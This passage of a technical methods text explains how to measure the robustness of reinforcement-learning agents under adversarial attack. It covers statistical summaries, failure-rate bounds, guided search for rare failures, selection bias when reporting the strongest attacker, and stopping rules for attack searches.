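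The opposite error is more dangerous. If the victim collapses in fewer than a quarter of episodes, the IQM discards all of those episodes. The next table shows a hypothetical victim that scores 4,000 when it survives and 500 when it collapses.

| Episodes that collapse | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 3,650 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 24% | 3,160 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
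| 40% | 2,600 | 4,000 | 2,950 |
| 60% | 1,900 | 500 | 1,550 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 500 | 500 |

The median is even less sensitive than the IQM until half the episodes collapse, and then it drops all at once. If the true collapse rate is 45 per cent, about one in five 50-episode tests would give a median of 500 instead of 4,000.

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the IQM to summarise training runs across many games, with each run's score already averaged over 100 episodes, and to stop a few extreme games from dominating the result. But when a tester applies it to single episodes under attack, the lowest quarter of returns, which the IQM discards, may contain the failures the test is meant to find. They also proposed a curve showing the share of scores above each possible value, which suits attacked returns much better. If the agent collapses in some episodes and survives in others, the curve drops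 once near the collapse score and again near the survival score.

Split returns also make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. If the imaginary victim collapses in 2 per cent of episodes, its true mean is 3,930, but 36 per cent of 50-episode tests will contain no collapse. Each of those tests gives an average near 4,000 and a very narrow interval that excludes 3,930, so a nominal 95 per cent interval misses the true mean in more than a third of tests.

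The bootstrap doesn't solve this. It draws n returns at random from the n observed ones, with repeats allowed, and computes their average. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the interval. The method doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, but it can't draw a collapse that didn't occur in the test. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but advises looking at the underlying distribution first and notes that the method generally needs more data to give tight intervals. Agarwal and colleagues found that their version gave intervals that were too narrow with three runs per game, but worked well from about ten. However, they pooled results from 26 games, which a tester with one victim on one robot can't do.

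Zhang and colleagues' tables seem to show an unstable standard deviation. They list two scores without an attack for what appears to be the same HalfCheetah agent, 6,157 ± 852 and 6,300 ± 261. One very bad episode among the 50 could account for most of the difference in both the average and the standard deviation.

If the returns have known limits, a tester can use a bound that holds for any distribution. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, discuss Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape. For returns between 0 and a, the true average is, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than

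a · √(ln 20 / 2n)

below the measured one. With a = 5,000, this allowance is 865 points for 50 episodes and 194 for 1,000. The bound is safe but wide, because it allows for the worst possible shape.

### Bounds on failure and win rates

Counting failures avoids many of these problems. The tester defines a failure, such as a fall or a return below 1,000, before the test and records only whether each episode fails. The count then follows a binomial distribution regardless of how the returns vary. An exact binomial interval contains every failure rate that would make the observed count reasonably likely.

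With no failures in n episodes, the highest rate p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three.

| Episodes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

To show that a victim fails in at most 1 per cent of episodes under an attack, a tester needs 299 episodes without a failure. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473.

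Win rates in games work the same way. The ring attacker's 72 per cent win rate against KataGo at ten million visits came from 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 57 to 84 per cent. The "gift" attack won none of its 200 games after the developer trained KataGo against it, which puts an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on its win rate. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the rule that stopped early passing, which lowers the limit to 0.3 per cent. That result is statistically solid, but it applies only to that attacker.

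### Searching for rare failures

Random episodes are a slow way to find failures that happen once in 100,000 attempts. Uesato and colleagues studied this with a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. Their search only chose starting conditions, such as the humanoid's pose or the shape of the track, from those the environment could produce by itself, and didn't perturb anything.

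The humanoid trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then failed about once in 110,000. By the formula above, even 300,000 random test episodes would have a 6.5 per cent chance of showing no failure. The paper's appendix gives a chance of more than 50 per cent that 2/p episodes contain no failure, which exaggerates the problem. The correct figure is e⁻², or 13.5 per cent.

A network that predicts failures could guide the search, but the finished agent fails too rarely to provide examples. Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from earlier, weaker versions of the agent:

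1. During training, they recorded each starting condition, the version of the agent, and whether it failed.
2. They trained a network f to predict the probability of failure from this information.
3. At test time, they drew 10,000 possible starts for the humanoid, or 1,000 for the car, and ran only the one with the highest prediction.
4. They repeated the third step with new draws until the agent failed.

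| Median episodes needed to find a failure | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starts chosen with the predictor | 5 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The failure rate during such a search is far higher than in normal use, so it can't be used to estimate risk. A second method corrects for this through importance sampling. It tests dangerous starts more often than they normally occur and gives each failure a lower weight to compensate. If the method picks a start 20 times as often as normal, a failure there counts as one-twentieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every start that can fail has some chance of being picked. This method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95 per cent of the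 time, while random testing needed 510,000.

The method can still miss a type of failure that the predictor rates as very unlikely, and the estimate will then usually be too low. It also relies on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions.

Finding no failures may not even help a tester choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing found no failures in 36, so it couldn't rank those versions. The guided method selected one that was more than three times as reliable. A tester could use the same method with a fixed attack switched on to find the starts from which that attack succeeds.

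### Variation across episodes, adversaries and victims

Results vary from episode to episode, from one trained adversary to another, and from one trained victim to another. Repeating only the episodes, the adversary's training or the victim's training doesn't measure the variation from the other two.

| What the tester repeats | Claim that the results support |
|---|---|
| Episodes with one victim and one adversary | This adversary brings this victim's return down to a certain level |
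| Adversary training against one victim | This method of attack reliably finds a damaging adversary for this victim |
| Victim training, with new adversaries for each victim | This defence tends to produce victims that withstand the attack |

A tester needs only one strong adversary and enough episodes to refute a claim about one victim. Testing a claim about a defence requires several victims, because agents trained with the same recipe can differ, as the three AT-DQN agents did, and running more episodes would not remove those differences.

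Unattacked agents also vary from run to run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten HalfCheetah runs that used the same algorithm and settings but different random seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split the runs like this, so this split may be unusually extreme, but a researcher who compares two methods with five runs each sees only one split. In a similar example from Colas and colleagues, two sets of five HalfCheetah runs differed significantly under both Welch's test and a bootstrap test, although their true performances were the same.

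The sources of noise combine as follows when a tester trains V victims, trains K adversaries against each, and runs n episodes with each adversary:

standard error² = σ_V²/V + σ_A²/(VK) + σ_E²/(VKn)

Here σ_V, σ_A and σ_E are the standard deviations due to victims, adversaries and episodes. The formula applies to the average over adversaries, not the strongest one. Suppose the standard deviations are 600, 300 and 1,000 points, and each victim faces one adversary.

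| Victims | Episodes per victim | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 396 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 388 |
| 21 | 50 | 1,050 | 150 |

Running 20 times as many episodes on the same three victims barely helps, while training more victims helps a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained 21 victims per method but ran only 50 episodes per attack, while Andam and colleagues (2026) trained with three seeds and ran 1,000. For the same spread of returns, the standard error of an attack's mean return on a given victim is less than a quarter as large with 1,000 episodes as with 50.

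The earlier protocol gives more information about a typical victim. With three victims, the range from the lowest score to the highest contains the true median of the training method 75 per cent of the time. With 21, the range from the sixth-lowest score to the sixteenth-lowest contains it 97 per cent of the time. A newly trained victim has a one in four chance of scoring lower than all of the first three, but a one in 22 chance of scoring lower than all 21.

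Zhang and colleagues used only part of this advantage. They reported only the median victim and ran SA-RL only on that one, so their results don't show how much its damage varies between victims. The ± figures in both papers measure variation between episodes, so neither can serve as an error bar for a defence.

Even 21 victims may be too few for a close comparison between defences. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and concluded that reliable median scores needed about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly considered enough. Testers are unlikely to attack that many victims when the search takes over 1,000 CPU-hours for each one. They could run the full search on a few victims and an attack that needs less computation, such as a small Robust Sarsa search, on many more.

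### Using the same starts for both attacks

When a tester compares two attacks on the same victim, some starting states are harder than others for both. Running each attack from the same list of environment seeds removes part of this noise. The tester subtracts the two returns for each seed and analyses the differences. If the returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average difference is

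√((s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / n)

Suppose two attacks are each run for 50 episodes, and the returns under each have a standard deviation of 1,000. With separate seeds, the difference between their mean returns has a standard error of 200. Using the same seeds for both attacks reduces it to 126 if the paired returns have a correlation of ρ = 0.6. Reaching that precision with separate seeds would take 2.5 times as many episodes.

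Pairing would hardly help with the Hopper comparison. Robust Sarsa's standard deviation is only 42, so its results can share little variation with SA-RL's. Even a perfect correlation would reduce the number of episodes needed per attack only from 1,690 to about 1,510.

For split returns, the episodes that help compare two attacks are those where only one attack succeeds. Suppose a tester runs attacks A and B from the same 1,000 starts. The victim collapses under both in 400 cases, under A alone in 120, and under B alone in 80, so the collapse rates are 52 per cent for A and 48 per cent for B. Because the starts are paired, the standard error of this 4-point difference is 1.4 points, and the difference is significant. If each attack had been run from its own 1,000 starts, the standard error would be 2.2 points, too large to show that A is stronger.

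The correlation between paired episodes may be small in practice, because two attacks can push the victim into quite different situations within a few steps. If the correlation is negative, pairing increases the noise, so the tester should measure it instead of assuming that pairing helps. Each episode also needs its own seed, so that an early fall under one attack can't change where the next episode starts. The environment should draw its random numbers separately from the victim and the attacker. Otherwise, an attack that draws more numbers would change later events in the environment.

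Andam and colleagues' library saves the seeds and the return of every episode, which is most of the data a paired analysis needs. Their evaluation runs 50 episodes under each of 20 seeds, so a tester who reuses the code should check that the episodes match before pairing them.

Shared seeds make a comparison more precise only if there are enough of them to represent the environment. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a fixed set of seeds may favour one algorithm over another and doesn't show how an algorithm would perform with different seeds. The same applies to attacks, so an attack that wins on 50 shared starts should also have to win on a new set.

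## Choosing the worst of many attackers and deciding when to stop

After training many attackers, a tester usually reports the victim's lowest average return against any of them. This figure tends to be too low, because the attacker with the lowest result is often one whose test episodes happened to go badly for the victim. The bias grows with the number of attackers, so a larger search can appear to find stronger attacks when the lower return is only due to chance.

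### Why the lowest average is too low

Suppose a* is the truly strongest of N trained attackers. The lowest measured average can't be higher than the measured average for a*, because a* is one of the candidates. The measured average for a* is correct on average, so the lowest one is, on average, at or below the true value for a*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the same result for any method that picks the option with the lowest estimated cost, and calls it the "optimizer's curse". *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) covers the opposite case, in which the highest of several averages is too high.

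The bias is largest when all the attackers are equally strong, since only noise then decides which one comes out lowest. If each attacker plays n episodes and single episodes have a standard deviation of s, the lowest average falls below the truth by about

c_N · s/√n

Here c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.75 for 200 draws. If the standard deviation is 800, the lowest of 200 averages is about 310 points too low after 50 episodes per attacker and about 70 points too low after 1,000.

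| Equally strong attackers tested | Average shortfall, 50 episodes each | Average shortfall, 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 174 | 39 |
| 50 | 254 | 57 |
| 100 | 284 | 63 |
| 200 | 311 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 367 | 82 |

Each column gives a best-so-far curve, which plots the lowest average against the number of attackers tested. The curve keeps falling even though no attacker is stronger than the first, so a tester who treats every new low as progress may never stop searching. There is a 50 per cent chance that the second hundred attackers will include a lower average than any in the first hundred. If they do, and each attacker is tested for 50 episodes, the new low is about 54 points below the old one on average.

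The tester can check whether the attackers really differ by comparing the spread of their averages with the spread that noise alone would cause. In this example, noise alone would give the averages a standard deviation of 113 points at 50 episodes. If the measured averages have a standard deviation of 300, the standard deviation of the attackers' true strengths is about √(300² − 113²), or 278.

The bias almost disappears when one attacker is much stronger than the others. If one of the 200 attackers were 640 points stronger than the rest, it would nearly always have the lowest average, and that average would be biased downward by less than one point.

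In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported a return of 2,908 ± 1,136 for the SA-PPO agent on Walker2d under the strongest SA-RL adversary. If they trained 200 equally strong adversaries, choosing the lowest result would make that figure about 440 points too low on average. This is an upper limit on the error, since the adversaries surely differed in strength. For the Advis agent on Walker2d, Andam and colleagues reported a lowest result of 2,155 ± 1,463 from 600 SA-RL adversaries. The same calculation gives a smaller upper limit of about 140 points because each adversary played 1,000 episodes, although it treats their interquartile mean as an ordinary mean.

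### Two errors that need not cancel

Picking the lowest average makes the victim look too fragile, while a weak attack makes it look too robust. Suppose that all 200 attackers would leave the victim with a true average return of 3,000, but by chance the lowest of their 50-episode averages is about 2,690. That reported figure is 210 points too low if the worst-case return is 2,900, but 1,190 points too high if the worst-case return is 1,500.

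Running 1,000 episodes per attacker would raise the reported figure to about 2,930. That would nearly remove the error in the first case but increase it to 1,430 in the second, where noise had been offsetting part of the attack gap. The tester doesn't know the worst-case return, so they can't tell whether noise is offsetting the attack gap.

### Re-testing on fresh episodes

The simplest remedy is to use separate episodes for choosing an attacker and for measuring it:

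1. Run every attacker on a small number of screening episodes.
2. Keep the few that leave the lowest averages, and run them on new episodes to choose one.
3. Freeze that attacker, run it on a third set of episodes, and report only the result from this set.

The third set of episodes matters because choosing among finalists brings back some of the selection bias. With a standard deviation of 800 per episode, the lowest average among ten equally strong finalists is still expected to be about 71 points too low after 300 episodes each. A tester with 10,000 episodes could use 25 for each of 200 attackers, 300 for each of ten finalists, and the last 2,000 for the winner. The winner's average over those 2,000 episodes would have a standard error of 18 points and no selection bias.

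Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in experiments that compare treatments and then adopt the one with the best results. They separate the error in estimating the chosen treatment from the loss caused by choosing the wrong one. For attacks, let R be the lowest measured average and â the attacker that produced it. Their identity becomes

J(π, â) − R = [J(π, a*) − R] + [J(π, â) − J(π, a*)]

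The left side is the amount by which R understates the victim's true return against the chosen attacker. The first bracket compares R with the victim's true return against the strongest attacker trained. The second, called regret, is the damage missed by choosing the wrong attacker. J(π, â) is a valid upper bound on the worst-case return, and fresh episodes give an unbiased estimate of it. They don't remove the regret, which is part of the attack gap.

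If the tester cannot run new episodes, cross-fitting is an alternative. The tester uses half of the episodes to choose the attacker that gives the agent the lowest score, measures that attacker on the other half, swaps the halves, and averages the two results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected figure was best when they differed greatly. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* also notes that the bias and variance of such methods depend heavily on the problem. The tester may also end up choosing a different attacker on each half, and the average then describes neither. New episodes in a simulator are usually easy to get, so a fresh test is the better choice.

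### More attackers or more episodes

A screen that is too short may discard the strongest attacker. Suppose one of 200 attackers is 400 points stronger than the other 199, which are all equal, and the tester keeps the best ten. The strong attacker makes the final ten 47 per cent of the time when each attacker is screened for 10 episodes, 80 per cent with 25 episodes and 97 per cent with 50. Beyond 50 episodes, more screening adds little in this example, and the time would be better spent training more attackers.

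The 2026 protocol used by Andam and colleagues shows how many steps could be saved. Each attacker plays 1,000 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps, for a total of up to a million. That is half as many steps as it takes to train an SA-RL or PA-AD adversary, and five times as many as it takes to train a Robust Sarsa value function without the smoothness penalty. Testing all 2,328 attackers takes up to 2.3 billion steps, on top of about 4.2 billion for training.

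Screening each attacker on 50 episodes and re-testing the best 20 on 1,000 new episodes would take at most 136 million steps. The other 2.2 billion steps would be enough to train and screen over 1,000 more SA-RL adversaries. The real saving would be smaller, because episodes end early when the robot falls and a training step takes more computation than a test step.

Successive halving, a method for tuning hyperparameters, removes the need to choose a single screening length. It tests all the candidates briefly, drops the weaker half, doubles the number of episodes for the rest, and repeats. Starting with 200 attackers, the tester could run rounds of 10, 20, 40 and 80 episodes per attacker. Each round takes 2,000 episodes, and about 12 attackers remain after the fourth. The strong attacker from the last example would survive the first round 94 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent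 if the tester kept only ten attackers after the same 10 episodes. The tester still has to run a fresh test on the winner.

The tester can also apply halving during training by stopping the adversaries that have made the least progress. This is riskier because it could eliminate an attacker that improves late, as the ring attacker in Go did.

### Choosing the victim that did best

Researchers also choose which victim agent to report, and reporting the one that held up best under attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. Choosing the attacker that gives the lowest score creates a bias in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to be equal.

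An agent can be lucky in its test episodes or in the adversaries trained against it. Running the same adversaries on fresh episodes corrects only for luck in the episodes. To correct for luck in the adversaries, the tester must choose the agent first and then train new adversaries against it with new seeds.

A developer who plans to deploy the best agent can report its result and attack it again with new adversaries. A researcher who wants to show what a defence usually achieves should instead report a typical agent, such as the median.

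Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 agents, but this removed only part of the selection. They trained 21 agents at each value they tried for κ, the weight of the SA-PPO training penalty, and then chose the κ whose median agent had the highest return under the strongest attack. The reported agent is therefore typical of agents trained at the best-performing κ.

Andam and colleagues searched more settings for their own method, Advis, than for SA-Reg and Radial. Their list for Advis gives 135 combinations, while the list for SA-Reg and Radial gives 72 if the two learning rates vary separately. If all the settings were equally robust and luck alone gave their scores a standard deviation of 300 points, the best of 72 would look about 720 points too robust, and the best of 135 about 780. That 60-point difference would account for most of Advis's 83-point lead over Radial on HalfCheetah,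 but little of its 441-point lead over SA-Reg on Hopper.

| | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Andam and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reported | Lowest average within each kind of attack | Lowest interquartile mean within each kind of attack |
| Test episodes per attacker | 50 | 1,000 |
| Victim reported | Median of 21 agents, at the κ with the best median | Most robust agent after an initial screen |
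| Initial screen of victims | Random, critic, MAD and Robust Sarsa attacks, used to find the median | 20 random learned attackers in one paper, 40 Robust Sarsa attackers in the other |
| Fresh re-test of the chosen attacker | None described | None described |
| New attackers after choosing the victim | SA-RL only, but κ was also chosen on results under all attacks | None described |

The 2026 protocol has much less noise per attacker, but its choice of victim favours the defence more. Neither the noise nor the choice of victim changes the largest differences in the published tables, which are thousands of points. Gaps of about a hundred points between defences are much less certain.

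### A rule for stopping

To decide whether a search has gone far enough, the tester needs to estimate how much more damage further effort would do. The tester fixes the margin δ before the search and then follows these steps:

1. Freeze the strongest attacker found so far.
2. Train a new batch of attackers, including at least one family that the search has not used.
3. Screen the new batch and freeze its strongest attacker.
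4. Run both frozen attackers on the same fresh episodes.
5. Subtract the new attacker's average return from the old one's, and compute a confidence interval for this improvement.

If the interval's upper end is below δ, the attack is saturated for the families tried. If the lower end is above δ, it is not saturated, and the new attacker becomes the baseline for the next comparison. If δ lies inside the interval, the result is undecided and the tester needs more fresh episodes.

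Step 4 must include the old attacker. If the tester reused the old attacker's screening average and it happened to be 310 points too low, a new attacker that was really 300 points stronger would appear no better, and the tester would stop too early.

After a search has tried 200 attackers, a batch of 20 more from the same search has only a 9 per cent chance of containing the strongest of all 220. Such a batch will usually pass even if the search is far from finished, so the batch should include about as many attackers from old families as the earlier search tried. It should also include enough attackers from any new family to have a good chance of including a strong configuration.

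The batch needs a new family because another kind of attack may do far more damage, as Robust Sarsa did to the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d. Even so, passing the test doesn't prove that the attack gap is below δ, since every family tried may miss the same weakness.

### Why "no significant improvement" is not enough

The default assumption in an ordinary significance test is that the new attacker is no stronger, so a tester who stops when there is no significant improvement is more likely to stop after a noisy experiment.

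Suppose the new attacker is 300 points stronger, and returns under both attackers have a standard deviation of 800. A tester who runs 50 separate episodes with each attacker would fail to find a significant improvement 53 per cent of the time, rising to 78 per cent with 20 episodes each.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin unless the data rule this out. The usual version checks both directions, but here only improvement matters, because a much weaker new attacker doesn't change the result. Requiring the upper end of a 95 per cent interval for the improvement to be below δ limits the chance of wrongly stopping to about 2.5 per cent when the true improvement equals δ. Running fewer episodes widens the interval, which makes the test harder to pass.

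With a margin of 300 and 50 episodes each, the upper end is about 314 points above the measured improvement, so the test could pass only if the new attacker measured at least 14 points weaker than the old one. If the two are in fact equally strong, the tester needs about 112 episodes each for an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the new attacker is 150 points stronger, which is still within the margin, the tester needs about 446.

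The 2.5 per cent limit also holds only if the tester looks at the data once. A tester who checks after every few episodes and stops at the first pass has many chances to pass by luck. With five equally spaced looks, the risk of wrongly stopping rises to about 7 per cent, and with ten looks to almost 10 per cent. The tester can fix the number of looks in advance and apply the Bonferroni correction, which for five looks means using 99 per cent intervals instead of 95 per cent.

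Repeated batches create a similar problem, since each one is another chance to pass by luck. The tester can set a maximum number of batches and divide the permitted error among them too. Each batch needs fresh episodes, because the old ones have already influenced the search.

### An invented example with three endings

The following figures are invented. A developer requires a walking robot to keep an average return of at least 2,500 under attack and sets a margin of 300 points. The tester trains 200 SA-RL adversaries, and the strongest leaves the robot with an average return of 2,780 on its screening episodes. The new batch contains 200 more SA-RL adversaries, 100 Robust Sarsa attackers and 100 PA-AD adversaries.

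The tester plans one batch and will check the results at most twice, after 400 and after 2,500 fresh episodes. To keep the total error at 2.5 per cent, each interval extends 2.24 standard errors either side of the measured improvement. On the first 400 episodes, the old attacker leaves the robot with 3,050 points, 270 more than in screening. The paired differences between the two attackers have a standard deviation of 1,000, so the standard error is 50.

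| Return under the new attacker | Improvement | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,960 | 90 | −22 to 202 | Saturated for the families tried |
| 2,300 | 750 | 638 to 862 | Not saturated |
| 2,800 | 250 | 138 to 362 | Undecided |

With a return of 2,960, the whole interval is below the margin, so the tester can stop. The robot would still meet its requirement if a stronger attack lowered the return by another 300 points, to 2,660. This conclusion applies to SA-RL, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD with the settings searched, and a different family of attacks could still overturn it.

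A return of 2,300 means the search is clearly unfinished. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 800, the standard error of this average is 40, so the robot has also failed its requirement. A developer who only wants to know whether the robot passes can stop here, but one who wants to estimate the worst-case return needs another batch.

With a return of 2,800, the improvement is five standard errors above zero, so the new attacker is almost certainly stronger, but it is still unclear whether it is stronger by more than 300 points. If the improvement is still 250 after 2,500 episodes, the interval narrows to between 205 and 295, and the verdict becomes saturated for the families tried. If the interval still contains 300 at this second look, the tester should report the final verdict as undecided.

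### What to report

Andam and colleagues note that earlier papers often leave out which hyperparameters they tuned and what values they tried. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a plateau came from a thorough search or a narrow one. For others to check a verdict of saturation, a report should state:

- The threat model, including the perturbation budget, the attacker's access to the victim and any limit on its compute.
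- How the researchers chose the victim, how many agents and settings they tried, and whether they trained new attackers after choosing it.
- The margin, the reason for it, and confirmation that they set it before the search.
- Every attack family, with its search ranges, training length, number of configurations and number of seeds, including runs that failed.
- The number of screening episodes, the rule for choosing finalists and the number of finalists.
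- The number of fresh episodes and their seeds, whether the attackers shared them, and the mean, standard deviation and full distribution of returns.
- The size and make-up of the last batch, with the measured improvement and its interval.
- The number of batches and looks at the data, both planned and actual, and how the researchers corrected for them.
- The compute used for training, screening and final tests.

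Researchers should also release the trained weights of the victim and the finalists so that others can run them on new episodes. The library from Andam and colleagues saves enough data for cross-fitting, but its documentation doesn't list the trained attacker among the saved files, so users should save the attacker's weights separately.
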